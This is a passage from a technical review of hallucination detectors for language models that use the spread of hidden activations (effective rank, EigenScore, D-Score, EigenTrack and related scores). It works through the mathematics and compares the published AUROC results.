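In October 2025, Wang and colleagues kept the sampled answers and the middle layer but replaced the log-determinant with effective rank. For each question, their main version works as follows:

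1. Sample ten answers at temperature 1.0.
2. Take the hidden activation of each answer's last token at the middle layer.
3. Place the ten vectors side by side in a matrix, without centring them. For Llama-2-7b-chat it has 4,096 rows and 10 columns.
4. Compute the effective rank from the matrix's ten singular values.

The result lies between 1 and 10, and a high value means a likely hallucination. The method needs no training or second model. It took an average of 9.5 seconds per question, nearly all of it spent generating the ten answers, compared with 11.7 seconds for semantic entropy. Users can also take several layers from each answer, and five layers give a matrix with 50 columns.

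A vector depends only on the text up to its token, so samples with the same wording have the same vector, and repeats add no new direction. When every sample was "3%", Wang and colleagues found one singular value of 1,137 and nine that were zero apart from rounding error, so the effective rank was 1. The number of non-zero singular values can't exceed the number of different wordings. The score therefore depends heavily on how often the model repeats itself word for word, which a program could count without any activations. The activations add information about how similar the different wordings are.

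### Ten answers worked through

Suppose eight of the ten answers have one meaning and two have another. Assume for now that all answers with the same meaning share one vector of length one, and that the two vectors are perpendicular. The Gram matrix then contains an 8 × 8 block of ones, a 2 × 2 block of ones and zeros everywhere else. Its non-zero eigenvalues are 8 and 2.

The eigenvalue shares are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as the fractions of answers in the two clusters. The spectral entropy therefore equals the discrete semantic entropy, 0.50, and the effective rank is $e^{0.50}$, or 1.65. The two entropies agree for any number of meanings, as long as all the vectors are perpendicular and equally long.

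Wang and colleagues use singular values, which here are $\sqrt{8}$ and $\sqrt{2}$, with shares of 2/3 and 1/3, so the effective rank is 1.89. Taking square roots gives minority answers more weight. With a split of nine to one, the single minority answer raises the effective rank to 1.75, while the exponential of the cluster entropy is only 1.38.

Actual activation vectors need not be perpendicular. If ten answers split evenly between two meanings whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are $5(1+0.9) = 9.5$ and $5(1-0.9) = 0.5$. Effective rank is then 1.22 from eigenvalues and 1.62 from singular values, although the two meanings are equally common.

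The opposite error occurs when the model words one meaning in many ways. Ten different wordings with a similarity of 0.9 to one another give one eigenvalue of 9.1 and nine of 0.1. The table compares these cases. (The EigenScore column assumes that each vector's coordinates average zero.)

| Ten sampled answers | Exponential of cluster entropy | Effective rank, from eigenvalues | Effective rank, from singular values | EigenScore |
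|---|---|---|---|---|
| One meaning, one wording | 1 | 1 | 1 | −5.99 |
| Two meanings, 8 to 2, perpendicular | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.89 | −5.25 |
| Two meanings, 5 to 5, perpendicular | 2 | 2 | 2 | −5.20 |
| Two meanings, 5 to 5, similarity 0.9 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.62 | −5.37 |
| One meaning, ten wordings, similarity 0.9 | 1 | 1.65 | 5.81 | −1.84 |

Effective rank can therefore overcount or undercount meanings. When it is computed from eigenvalues, ten wordings of a single meaning score the same as an 8 to 2 split between two meanings. When it is computed from singular values, the ten wordings score almost three times as high as any split between two meanings with one wording each. EigenScore has the same problem, and it barely distinguishes an 8 to 2 split from an even one because it mostly reflects how many different vectors there are.

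Real activations reflect shared meaning only partly when the wording differs. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B was asked who the temple of Vesta was built for, and it answered sometimes "Vesta" and sometimes "the goddess vesta". Both are correct, so a perfect grouping by meaning would have given an effective rank of 1, but the measured value was 1.71. If seven of the ten answers were "Vesta", perpendicular vectors for the two wordings would have given 1.96. In that case, the similarity between the activations removed only about a quarter of the excess above 1.

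The vectors for different answers can be nearly perpendicular. When asked what became an official language of Canada in 1969, Llama-2-7b-chat answered "french", "Quebec" and "constitution". The three squared singular values were in the ratio 6.1 to 2.9 to 1.0, close to what ten answers would give if they were split 6, 3 and 1 among three perpendicular vectors. The effective rank was 2.82, and the model's main answer, "french", was correct. On a question about where the sphenoid bone is, the samples were "skull", "head" and "brain". The effective rank was similar, at 2.86, but the main answer, "brain", was wrong.

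A detector can still achieve a high AUROC without counting meanings, because AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks the answers. But a user can't conclude from a score of 2.8 that the model is choosing among roughly three meanings.

### Results on question answering

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-2-13b-chat and Mistral-7B, using four question sets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, Natural Questions comes from real web searches, BioASQ is biomedical and SQuAD tests reading comprehension. Effective rank had the highest AUROC in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, including all those with TriviaQA and BioASQ. These are the averages over the four sets:

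| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.774 |

All three scores are well above 0.5, which supports the basic idea. The evidence for preferring effective rank is much weaker, because an AUROC difference of 0.005 means the better detector correctly orders one more pair of answers in every 200.

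The tables have no error bars, and individual results vary by far more than the gap between effective rank and EigenScore. On SQuAD with Mistral-7B, effective rank's AUROC was 0.721 with ten samples, 0.695 with fifteen and 0.743 with twenty. EigenScore rose and fell in the same way, so the gap between them on shared samples is steadier than either score alone. Effective rank kept an average lead of 0.002 to 0.006 over EigenScore on every model when the number of samples changed. This lead may well be real, but it is too small to matter in most uses.

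The choice of layer also mattered little. With ten samples, using the last layer instead of the middle one lowered the average by at most 0.006. Chen and colleagues, however, had found the last layer much worse than the middle one for EigenScore on a set of conversational questions. The results may differ because short answers often repeat word for word, and exact copies have the same activations at every layer.

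Temperature matters much more. On Mistral-7B, effective rank averaged 0.777 at temperature 1.0, but 0.677 at 0.1 and 0.644 at 2.0. At both extremes it scored lower than P(False), a method that asks the model whether its own answer is false, which averaged 0.703 and 0.664. The model repeats its most likely answer at very low temperatures, even when that answer has little support, and gives varied answers at very high ones, even to questions it usually gets right. Chen and colleagues likewise found that EigenScore's performance dropped sharply above a temperature of 1.

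These results also depend on the word-overlap rule used to label answers. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.5. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. If that sequence makes up a fraction $P$ of the answer and $R$ of the reference, the score is $2PR/(P+R)$.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, gives examples of this rule mislabeling answers. When the reference is "1813", the correct answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores 0.15 and counts as a hallucination, because only one of its twelve words matches. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and counts as correct.

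When ROUGE-L wrongly rejects long answers, a detector based on sampling can look better than it is. Samples of a long answer have more room to differ in wording, which raises the detector's score, and the same length makes ROUGE-L more likely to reject the answer. The detector can then appear to predict errors when it is predicting length. Chen and colleagues changed only the ROUGE-L threshold, and EigenScore's AUROC for LLaMA-7B on conversational questions rose from 0.764 at a threshold of 0.3 to 0.835 at 0.7. Wang and colleagues defend ROUGE-L for short answers and recommend other methods for long ones.

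### Tests on newer models

Two later benchmarks tested EigenScore and semantic entropy on newer models and used another language model to judge correctness. Neither included the effective rank of sampled answers, so they test it only indirectly. Effective rank and EigenScore use the same vectors and performed almost identically in the original experiments, so a large drop in the performance of one is a reason to expect a drop in the other.

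*The Illusion of Progress* used ten samples per question on Llama-3.1-8B and a later version of Mistral-7B. These are the averages over three question sets, without example answers in the prompt:

| Model and score | ROUGE-L labels | Labels from a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Mistral-7B, EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 |
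| Mistral-7B, semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |

EigenScore leads on both models with ROUGE-L labels but trails by 0.06 to 0.07 with the judge's labels. Adding five example answers to the prompt, which makes the model's answers more uniform in style, reduced EigenScore's losses. It then reached about 0.75 and 0.69 with the judge's labels, still below semantic entropy's 0.77 and 0.73.

The judge is also imperfect. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, and the judge's chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.72, against 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The researchers picked answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures understate ROUGE-L's reliability on ordinary answers. The judge also labels refusals as hallucinations.

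EigenScore had a correlation of 0.83 with answer length on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, while semantic entropy's correlations were 0.44 and 0.63. This fits the worked example, in which extra wordings of one meaning raise EigenScore and leave the cluster entropy unchanged. Singular-value effective rank shares that weakness. In one of the cases that Wang and colleagues publish, Llama-2-13b-chat listed symptoms of a rare disease in long, differently worded answers, and the effective rank reached 7.80. The answer was wrong in that case, but a correct list of symptoms could vary just as much in wording. (The "eRank" in *The Illusion of Progress* is a different measure, which its researchers expected to be low for hallucinations.)

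The second benchmark gave lower numbers. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 detectors on models from the Llama and Qwen families, with five samples per question and a model judge. They excluded refusals. These are the AUROCs averaged over eight question-answering datasets:

| Model | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Lexical similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 0.625 | 0.657 |
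| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.645 | 0.660 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.594 | 0.590 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.598 | 0.587 | 0.609 |

Part of the drop may come from the set-up. Chen and colleagues found that EigenScore improves with more samples, up to about 15, and works better with the last token's vector than with an average over tokens. Li, Fang and colleagues used five samples and by default averaged over the answer's tokens. Their datasets also include multiple-choice questions, where the samples may differ only in a letter. But lexical similarity matched or beat EigenScore on every model with the same five samples, so on these questions the hidden activations added nothing to what the wording already showed.

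Results on other tasks varied widely. EigenScore ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 on school mathematics problems, which have a single short final answer, and from 0.50 to 0.55 on one-sentence summaries. Two faithful summaries of the same document will usually differ in wording, so spread across samples is a poor sign of error in summarization.

Counting the distinct meanings among sampled answers can still work on a recent model. In one test with Qwen3-4B, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.757 for this count, called NumSet. The probability that the model assigned to its answer did better, at 0.847. Researchers still use the spread of hidden activations across several answers for comparison, as in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026).

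### The argument for needing several answers

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Wang and colleagues therefore tried the three-layer windows described earlier, which need a single answer, but the AUROC was only about 0.57.

The average effective rank in those windows was near 1.9, the value that three equally long vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 would give. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar vectors because each layer adds an update to the vector it receives. The score may therefore mostly reflect the network's architecture, which is the same for right and wrong answers.

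Wang and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which would make several samples necessary. It starts from a standard identity for the variance of a hidden activation $h_t$ at step $t$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_t) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(h_t \mid \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid \theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which are treated as uncertain in this argument. The aleatoric part is the variation from picking tokens at random with the parameters fixed. The epistemic part, which is meant to represent missing knowledge, is how much the average activation would vary across sets of parameters that fit the training data.

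On this view, the aleatoric part is large because random token choices change later activations and the network amplifies those changes. The epistemic part is small because training leaves little doubt about a large model's parameters. The random variation within one answer therefore hides the model's lack of knowledge, and it takes several samples to reveal it.

The last step doesn't follow, because all ten answers come from one model with one fixed set of parameters. Their spread therefore estimates $\mathrm{Var}(h_t \mid \theta)$, which belongs to the aleatoric part. More samples make that estimate more precise, but they contain no information about how the model would behave with other parameters.

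Suppose that two models, A and B, fit the training data equally well, and that an activation is a single number. If each model produces +1 and −1 equally often, the aleatoric variance is 1 and the epistemic variance is 0. If A always produces +1 and B always produces −1, the aleatoric variance is 0 and the epistemic variance is 1. Sampling only from A gives a variance of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it misses the epistemic uncertainty it is supposed to reveal. Estimating that uncertainty would require several models, or a method that varies the parameters of one model.

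The supporting mathematics also has gaps. The lower bound on aleatoric variance multiplies the next token's total variance by the network's overall sensitivity, which is valid only if the token's variance is the same in every direction. If the network were insensitive to the directions in which the candidate tokens differ, the actual effect would be zero while the stated bound would be positive. The argument also assumes that most next-token choices are highly uncertain, which is doubtful for a short answer to a question the model nearly always gets right. Wang and colleagues call the analysis heuristic and describe its conclusion as a tendency under certain conditions.

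Even if the conclusion were correct, it wouldn't explain the failed trial, because the variance in the identity is across different possible answers, while the three-layer windows measure how a vector changes between layers within one answer.

Sampling still has a simpler justification, which is that a fixed model's probabilities can reflect missing knowledge. If the training data gave only weak support for a fact, the model may assign 40% to one answer, 35% to another and 25% to a third. Under the identity, this spread is aleatoric because the parameters don't change, but it still comes from a lack of knowledge, and ten samples show it more clearly than the text of one answer does. In the experiments above, such spread predicts errors to a moderate degree.

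Sampling can't show why the answers vary. A request for a prime number below 20 has eight correct answers, so a model that knows all of them can produce as much variety as one that is guessing. Measuring spread can also miss an error, because the effective rank is 1 when the model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample.

Sampling several answers is not the only option, because the token probabilities in a single answer already contain some information about the alternatives. Researchers have also reported success with other measures of spread within one text. The failed trial is evidence against averaging effective rank over three-layer windows on Llama-2-7b-chat, but it provides little evidence about detectors that compare the vectors of different tokens.

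## The view that spread within a single text shows conflict or noise

A detector that runs the model once over a single text doesn't need to sample several answers, and it can check text that a person or another model wrote. Its activation matrix has one vector per token of that text, so the spread of the vectors can't measure disagreement between answers. Researchers have proposed two other reasons why the activations for a false text should spread over more directions than those for a true one. The first is that when a claim conflicts with what the model has learned, the model encodes both the claim and the conflict, and the conflict takes up extra directions. The second is that activations lose their structure when generation is unreliable, so their spectrum moves closer to that of random noise.

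### Reading a false claim

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024) make an early version of the conflict argument in *LLM-Check*. They observe that when a model answers the same prompt several times, some answers are often true even if others are false. They infer that the model has some grasp of the fact and should react differently to a false version of it. To look for this reaction, they run the prompt and the finished answer through a model in a single pass, without generating anything new. If the model that generated the answer isn't available, another model can process it instead.

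The Hidden Score is the log-determinant described earlier, computed from the tokens of the prompt and answer together. Computing it at all 32 layers of Llama-2-7b took 2.7 seconds per text, compared with about 98 seconds for EigenScore, which needs several sampled answers.

This argument explains why the score would change, but not why it would rise. Sriramanan and colleagues treat high scores as a sign of hallucination. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) adapts their method but treats low scores as the warning sign, on the grounds that high scores reflect complete and well-structured representations.

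On FAVA-Annotation, the Hidden Score's AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.58 across three models. It varied by type of error, from 0.56 for subjective statements to 0.81 for invented ones, but the 0.81 figure comes from only 120 texts.

Another experiment by Sriramanan and colleagues is a better test of the conflict argument. They used 500 texts, some with deliberately inserted errors, and put the reference documents in the prompt. The model could compare each false claim with the evidence, so any conflict signal should have been strong. With Llama-2, the Hidden Score, which is a log-determinant, had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than guessing. The entropy of the next-token probabilities reached 0.74, so the model's output did differ on the altered texts. Some of that difference may be due to unnatural wording, since inserting an error can make a passage less probable for reasons unrelated to truth.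 Even so, the Hidden Score failed where it should have worked if the conflict argument were correct.

### When conflict adds directions

In July 2026, Raimondi and colleagues stated the argument mathematically and proposed that greater spread signals unreliable text. They suggest that a well-supported text has one coherent interpretation, so a few directions dominate its activations. A claim that conflicts with the model's information may add traces of counter-evidence, uncertainty or missing support. If these traces are strong and point in new directions, more singular values will be close to the largest one. The D-Score counts the singular values within a factor $\tau$ of the largest, and a high count is treated as a sign that the text may be unreliable.

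The proposition behind the D-Score splits the activation matrix into a coherent part $S$ and a conflict part $C$. It assumes that their singular directions are orthogonal (perpendicular) and that $C$'s largest singular value is no larger than $S$'s. If at least $q$ singular values of $C$ also reach the cutoff, which is $\sigma_1(S)/\tau$, adding the conflict part raises the count by $q$ or more:

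$$D_\tau(S+C) - D_\tau(S) \ge q .$$

By orthogonality, a change of coordinates puts $S$ and $C$ into separate blocks of one matrix, so the singular values of $S+C$ are those of $S$ and $C$ combined. The largest is still $\sigma_1(S)$, so the cutoff stays the same. Every direction that counted before still counts, and $C$ adds at least $q$ more. For example, if $S$ has singular values 10 and 6, $C$ has 7 and 3, and $\tau = 2$, the cutoff is 5 and the count rises from two to three.

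The proof assumes that the coherent and conflict parts are orthogonal both in their directions in activation space and in their patterns of weights across the tokens. Perpendicular directions alone are not enough, as a simple example shows. Suppose the coherent part is a single direction of strength 10 and the conflict part is a perpendicular direction of strength 8, but both have the same pattern across the tokens. Every token's vector then lies along one line between the two directions. The sum has a single singular value of about 12.8, so the count stays at one. A conflict signal with the same token pattern as the claim therefore adds nothing to the D-Score.

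For many real texts, the assumption can't hold exactly. A text of $T$ tokens can have at most $T$ orthogonal patterns across tokens. If the token vectors of the coherent part $S$ are linearly independent, $S$ has rank $T$ and uses all of these patterns, so $C$ has to be zero. A more realistic version would have to treat the weak directions of $S$ as negligible, but Raimondi and colleagues don't prove one.

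Without orthogonality, conflict can lower the count. Suppose $S$ has singular values 10 and 6, and the conflict adds 4 along the leading direction with the same token pattern. The values become 14 and 6, the cutoff rises from 5 to 7, and the count drops from two to one. The strength condition also matters, because in a spectrum where one direction holds 99.5% of the variance, no other direction can count unless $\tau$ is above 14.

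Raimondi and colleagues call the assumption idealised and say that the separation may hold only statistically. For the statistical case, they assume that sound texts usually have counts of at most $a$ and hallucinated texts usually have counts of at least $b$, with $a < b$. They then show that a threshold between $a$ and $b$ misclassifies few texts. This is true, but it assumes the separation that the conflict argument is supposed to explain.

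### How well the D-Score detects errors

The D-Score had a higher AUROC than the Hidden Score for every model and dataset tested, by 0.03 to 0.10. The RAGTruth results are for summaries.

| Model | D-Score, FAVA | Hidden Score, FAVA | D-Score, RAGTruth | Hidden Score, RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

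These results are modest and probably a little too high, because Raimondi and colleagues picked the best layer using the same texts. For Llama-3-8B on FAVA, many nearby combinations of layer and $\tau$ gave similar AUROCs, so the result doesn't depend on one particular setting.

The comparison also leaves out the Attention Score tested by Sriramanan and colleagues, which averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself. On FAVA it scored higher than the D-Score for all three models, with 0.72 for Llama-2-7B, 0.68 for Llama-3-8B and 0.72 for Vicuna-7B. On RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B it scored 0.54, lower than the D-Score. In both papers, three baselines based on output probabilities have identical AUROCs for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. This looks like a copying error, so those figures are a poor basis for comparison on Llama-3-8B.

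The conflict argument applies only to errors the model has some information about. Raimondi and colleagues define these using an ideal probe that reads everything the model computes and estimates whether each claim is supported. They acknowledge that nobody can build this probe. A missed error is therefore hard to count against the hypothesis, because the model may have had no information about it.

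To test the hypothesis anyway, they asked each model whether each text contained a hallucination and kept only the false texts that the model flagged. If conflict drives the D-Score, the D-Score should do better on these texts. The AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 for Llama-3-8B, on a subset of 118 texts, but it rose only from 0.64 to 0.65 for Vicuna-7B and stayed at 0.63 for Llama-2-7B.

The increase for Llama-3-8B is weak evidence. The published detection rates imply that the full FAVA set has 167 false and 167 sound texts, so a subset of 118 must leave out many sound texts too. The description of the selection doesn't explain why. If the subset has 59 texts of each kind, the standard error of its AUROC is about 0.05, nearly as large as the increase. The Hidden Score also rose on this subset, from 0.57 to 0.62, so the flagged texts may just be easier. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that much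 of the D-Score's error on the full set comes from models failing to recognise false claims, but results from one model out of three don't establish that.

The model had already flagged every false text in the subset when asked directly, so a user who asked the same question would also have less need for the D-Score there.

Matched true and false texts would make a better test. Sriramanan and colleagues give an example with two versions of a text about a dinosaur documentary, both with the same number of tokens. The false version changes "Allosaurus" to "Tyrannosaurus" and the Discovery Channel to the National Geographic Channel. The researchers compared only the attention values, which were higher around the false details. Computing the singular values for many such pairs, including some about facts the model hasn't learned, would show whether extra directions appear only when the model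 has information that conflicts with the text.

### What random noise looks like

The noise argument needs a description of a spectrum without any structure. Suppose that every number in $N$ vectors of length $D$ is independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The true variance is then the same in every direction, but the measured eigenvalues of the covariance still differ because the sample is finite. As $N$ and $D$ grow with a fixed ratio $q = D/N$, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has the density

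$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\sigma^2 q\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2(1 \pm \sqrt{q})^2 .$$

With 1,000 noise vectors of 250 numbers each and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the ratio of coordinates to vectors is 0.25 and the eigenvalues run from 0.25 to 2.25. The largest is nine times the smallest, even though the noise has the same variance in every direction. (When there are more coordinates than vectors, the excess eigenvalues are zero.) *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that a dominant direction can be distinguished from noise only if its eigenvalue is above the top of this range.

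A real signal adds variance along a few directions. The measured eigenvalue for such a direction separates from the noise only if the direction's true variance is greater than $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt{q})$, a threshold named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. In the example the threshold is 1.5, so a direction with a true variance of 1.4 can't be distinguished from the noise, while one with a true variance of 2 has a measured eigenvalue of about 2.5, just above the upper edge. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) also uses this kind of separation to compress models by keeping only the signal directions.

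Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, apply these results to hallucination. They expect factual text to have a few strong signal directions that stand out from the noise, and hallucinated text to lose them. (They also misstate the threshold, saying that the true variance must exceed the upper edge. A variance of 2 is below the edge of 2.25 in the example, yet its direction is detectable.)

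Noise and conflict can both raise effective rank, but they change the spectrum differently. The table shows two ways of adding the same total variance to a spectrum with two eigenvalues, 10 and 5.

| Eigenvalues | D-Score with τ = 2 | Participation ratio | Effective rank, from eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| With one strong new direction of 4 | 3 | 2.56 | 2.77 |
| With forty weak new directions of 0.1 | 2 | 2.88 | 6.01 |

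The D-Score detects the strong direction and misses the weak ones. Effective rank rises in both cases, but much more for noise. A study that reported both could help distinguish the two explanations.

### Are activations close to random?

Ettori and colleagues justify comparing activations with noise by noting that language models normalise their activations at every block. They argue that this, together with the usual training methods, leaves the vectors with a mean near zero and weakly correlated coordinates. But normalisation rescales each vector separately and does not make different tokens' vectors independent. A hundred identical vectors would still be identical after normalisation, and their matrix would have a rank of one. In the healthy Qwen3-0.6B described earlier, 99.5% of the variance at one layer lies along a single direction, which is also very far from random.

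The window sizes make the comparison harder. With 50 tokens and eight layers of 4,096 numbers each, every row has 32,768 numbers and $q$ is about 655. The non-zero eigenvalues of pure noise would lie between about 605 and 708 times $\sigma^2$, so they would be almost equal and the effective rank close to its maximum of 50. Neighbouring tokens in real text have related vectors, so even a hallucinated passage should be far from this baseline. The distance from noise could still usefully measure structure, but a small decrease in it wouldn't mean that the activations had become random.

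*Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) associates random-matrix statistics with correct reasoning. It examines attention matrices from Llama-3-8B on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. When the model answered correctly, neighbouring eigenvalues tended to avoid one another, as they do in large random matrices. When it hallucinated, their positions looked independent. This doesn't directly contradict Ettori and colleagues, whose argument concerns the overall distribution of eigenvalues from hidden activations rather than the spacing between eigenvalues of attention matrices. But it does show that "closer to random" is ambiguous unless a researcher specifies the matrix and the statistic.

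### Tracking the spectrum during generation

EigenTrack follows the spectrum while a model writes its answer:

1. At each token, join the hidden activations from several layers into one long vector.
2. Stack the vectors for the most recent $N$ tokens, and move this window forward as the model writes.
3. Compute the window's singular values and convert them to covariance eigenvalues.
4. Summarise the eigenvalues with 22 features, including spectral entropy, the sum of the largest eigenvalues, the ratios between neighbouring ones and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law.
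5. Pass the sequence of features to a small recurrent classifier, a neural network that reads one step at a time and keeps a running summary.

The classifier learns from answers labelled factual or hallucinated. The best version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.94 across seven models of up to 7 billion parameters, including 0.89 for LLaMa-7B and 0.93 for Qwen-7B. Windows of 25 to 50 tokens gave the best balance between accuracy and speed.

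These numbers are much higher than the D-Score's, but they don't show that spectral entropy is a good detector by itself. Ettori and colleagues don't report a result for entropy alone, and a trained classifier can use any pattern in the 22 features and in how they change over time. With only three features, the AUROC for LLaMa-7B ranged from 0.70 for the worst combination to 0.79 for the best.

The labels are a more serious problem. Ettori and colleagues took passages from HaluEval and paired each with its original question and an unrelated one written by another language model. They labelled answers to the original questions as factual and answers to the unrelated questions as hallucinated.

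Under this rule, a correct answer can count as a hallucination. If the passage is about a film and the unrelated question asks for the capital of Peru, the answer "Lima" counts as hallucinated. A wrong answer to the original question would count as factual. A judge model checked the answers for consistency, but Ettori and colleagues don't report how many labels it corrected.

The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise questions that don't fit the passage. Yeats and colleagues treat an answer paired with an unrelated question as a different fault from a false fact, and a detector for one may not work on the other. EigenTrack's success on a second task is consistent with this concern. It did even better, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.96, at distinguishing general web questions from questions about European law, a task that doesn't depend on whether the answers are true.

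Ettori's thesis, *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, reports that EigenTrack's accuracy starts near chance, improves most between 8 and 16 generated tokens and levels off after about 32. Ettori interprets this as a warning that comes before visible errors. But the question was unrelated to the passage before the model wrote its first token, so a classifier could also succeed early by detecting that mismatch. A useful control would be to ask unrelated questions that the model answers correctly. If EigenTrack flagged those answers too, it would be detecting the mismatch rather than the errors.

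### Larger leading eigenvalues alongside higher entropy

Ettori and colleagues report that, in an example with LLaMa-3B, hallucinated text had larger leading eigenvalues, which they describe as variance concentrated in a few directions. The text also had higher spectral entropy, which normally means that variance is spread more evenly, so the two findings seem incompatible.

Both can happen because Ettori defines the leading-eigenvalue feature as the sum of the five largest eigenvalues, without dividing by the total. This sum can increase just because the activations have more variance overall. Spectral entropy depends only on each eigenvalue's share of the total, so scale doesn't affect it.

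Consider two made-up spectra with ten eigenvalues each:

| | Spectrum A | Spectrum B |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest eigenvalues | 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| Five smallest | 0.2 each | 1 each |
| Sum of the five largest | 14 | 20 |
| Their share of the total | 93% | 80% |
| Spectral entropy | 1.28 | 2.06 |
| Median eigenvalue | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Spectrum B has the larger leading sum and the higher entropy, yet its variance is less concentrated. It also has a higher median eigenvalue, which Ettori and colleagues observed in hallucinated text too. Their findings are therefore consistent with activations that have both more total variance and a flatter spectrum. Dividing the leading sum by the total would show whether this is what happened. (Even the share could rise along with the entropy, if variance moved from the first direction to the next four.)

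The thesis interprets a large leading sum as a sign of structured, low-rank activations. On that reading, the feature would suggest that hallucinated text is more structured, which contradicts the noise argument. The theory in the thesis is also inconsistent, because one passage associates hallucination with a collapse into randomness and another with new correlated, low-rank disturbances. The entropy result supports the noise argument, but the leading-eigenvalue result doesn't test it.

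### Hidden-state entropy and output entropy

A mathematical link between the entropy of hidden activations and uncertainty about the next token would give single-text methods a firmer basis. Gao, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUE*, claim such a link. Their first proposition states that, near the last layer, the entropy of the output is approximately no greater than the entropy of the hidden state plus a small constant $\delta$. Leaving out the average over model parameters, it is

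$$H[y] \lesssim H[h] + \delta,$$

where $y$ is the next token and $h$ is the hidden state.

The entropy in this proposition, $H[h]$, measures how unpredictable the hidden state is when it varies at random, whereas spectral entropy measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over its axes. Multiplying all the vectors by ten raises $H[h]$ but leaves spectral entropy unchanged. Even a correct proof of the proposition would therefore not show whether high spectral entropy predicts uncertain output.

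The proposition also has problems of its own. For ordinary discrete entropies, the chain rule gives

$$H[y] \le H[h] + H[y \mid h],$$

and Gao and colleagues assume that the last term is very small because late hidden states are informative about the output. But the final hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token, not the token itself. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, $H[y \mid h]$ is 0.69 even when $h$ is known exactly. The term is small only when the model is already nearly certain, which excludes the cases that an uncertainty detector is meant to find.

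Hidden states are also continuous, and the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. Suppose $h$ is a single number spread evenly over an interval of length 0.01, and the next token depends on which half $h$ falls in. The output entropy is 0.69 and $H[y \mid h]$ is zero, but $H[h]$ is −4.6, so the bound fails.

FLUE can still be useful as a detector. It selects consecutive layers with similar hidden states and mixes them using random weights to simulate several outputs from one pass. A second model then converts the uncertainty at each token into a score for the whole answer. Averaged over eight models, FLUE had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on three question sets and a lower one on two. On Llama-3.1-8B, the newest model tested, it averaged 0.64 over the five sets, compared with 0.81 for semantic entropy. None of these results test the spectrum of the activations.

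### Evidence that false answers are less spread out

In *D2HScore*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) predict the opposite of what the conflict and noise arguments do. They expect the token vectors of a good answer to vary, because each token contributes new information, and those of a hallucinated answer to lie close together. To compute their dispersion score, they measure the mean distance of an answer's token vectors from their average at each layer, then average these distances over layers.

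On school mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers were more dispersed than wrong ones, and low dispersion detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74. On reading-comprehension questions, the AUROC for dispersion alone ranged from 0.58 with Qwen1.5-7B to 0.96 with a version of Llama-8B trained for long reasoning. The average probability of the most likely tokens also detected that reasoning model's errors well, with an AUROC of 0.92.

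The full D2HScore adds a measure of how far the average vector of the important tokens moves between neighbouring layers, where a small movement is a warning. Ding and colleagues choose the important tokens by how much attention they receive from the final token. The combined score did better than either part alone on all four models in the reading-comprehension test, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.98.

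A cloud of points can have low dispersion and high effective rank, because mean distance from the centre measures the cloud's size and effective rank measures its shape. The flattened cloud from earlier, (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), has a mean distance of 2 and an effective rank of 1.38, computed from eigenvalues. A small round cloud, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), has a mean distance of 1 and an effective rank of 2. If correct answers resembled the flattened cloud and wrong answers resembled the small round one, Ding and colleagues and Raimondi and colleagues could both be right.

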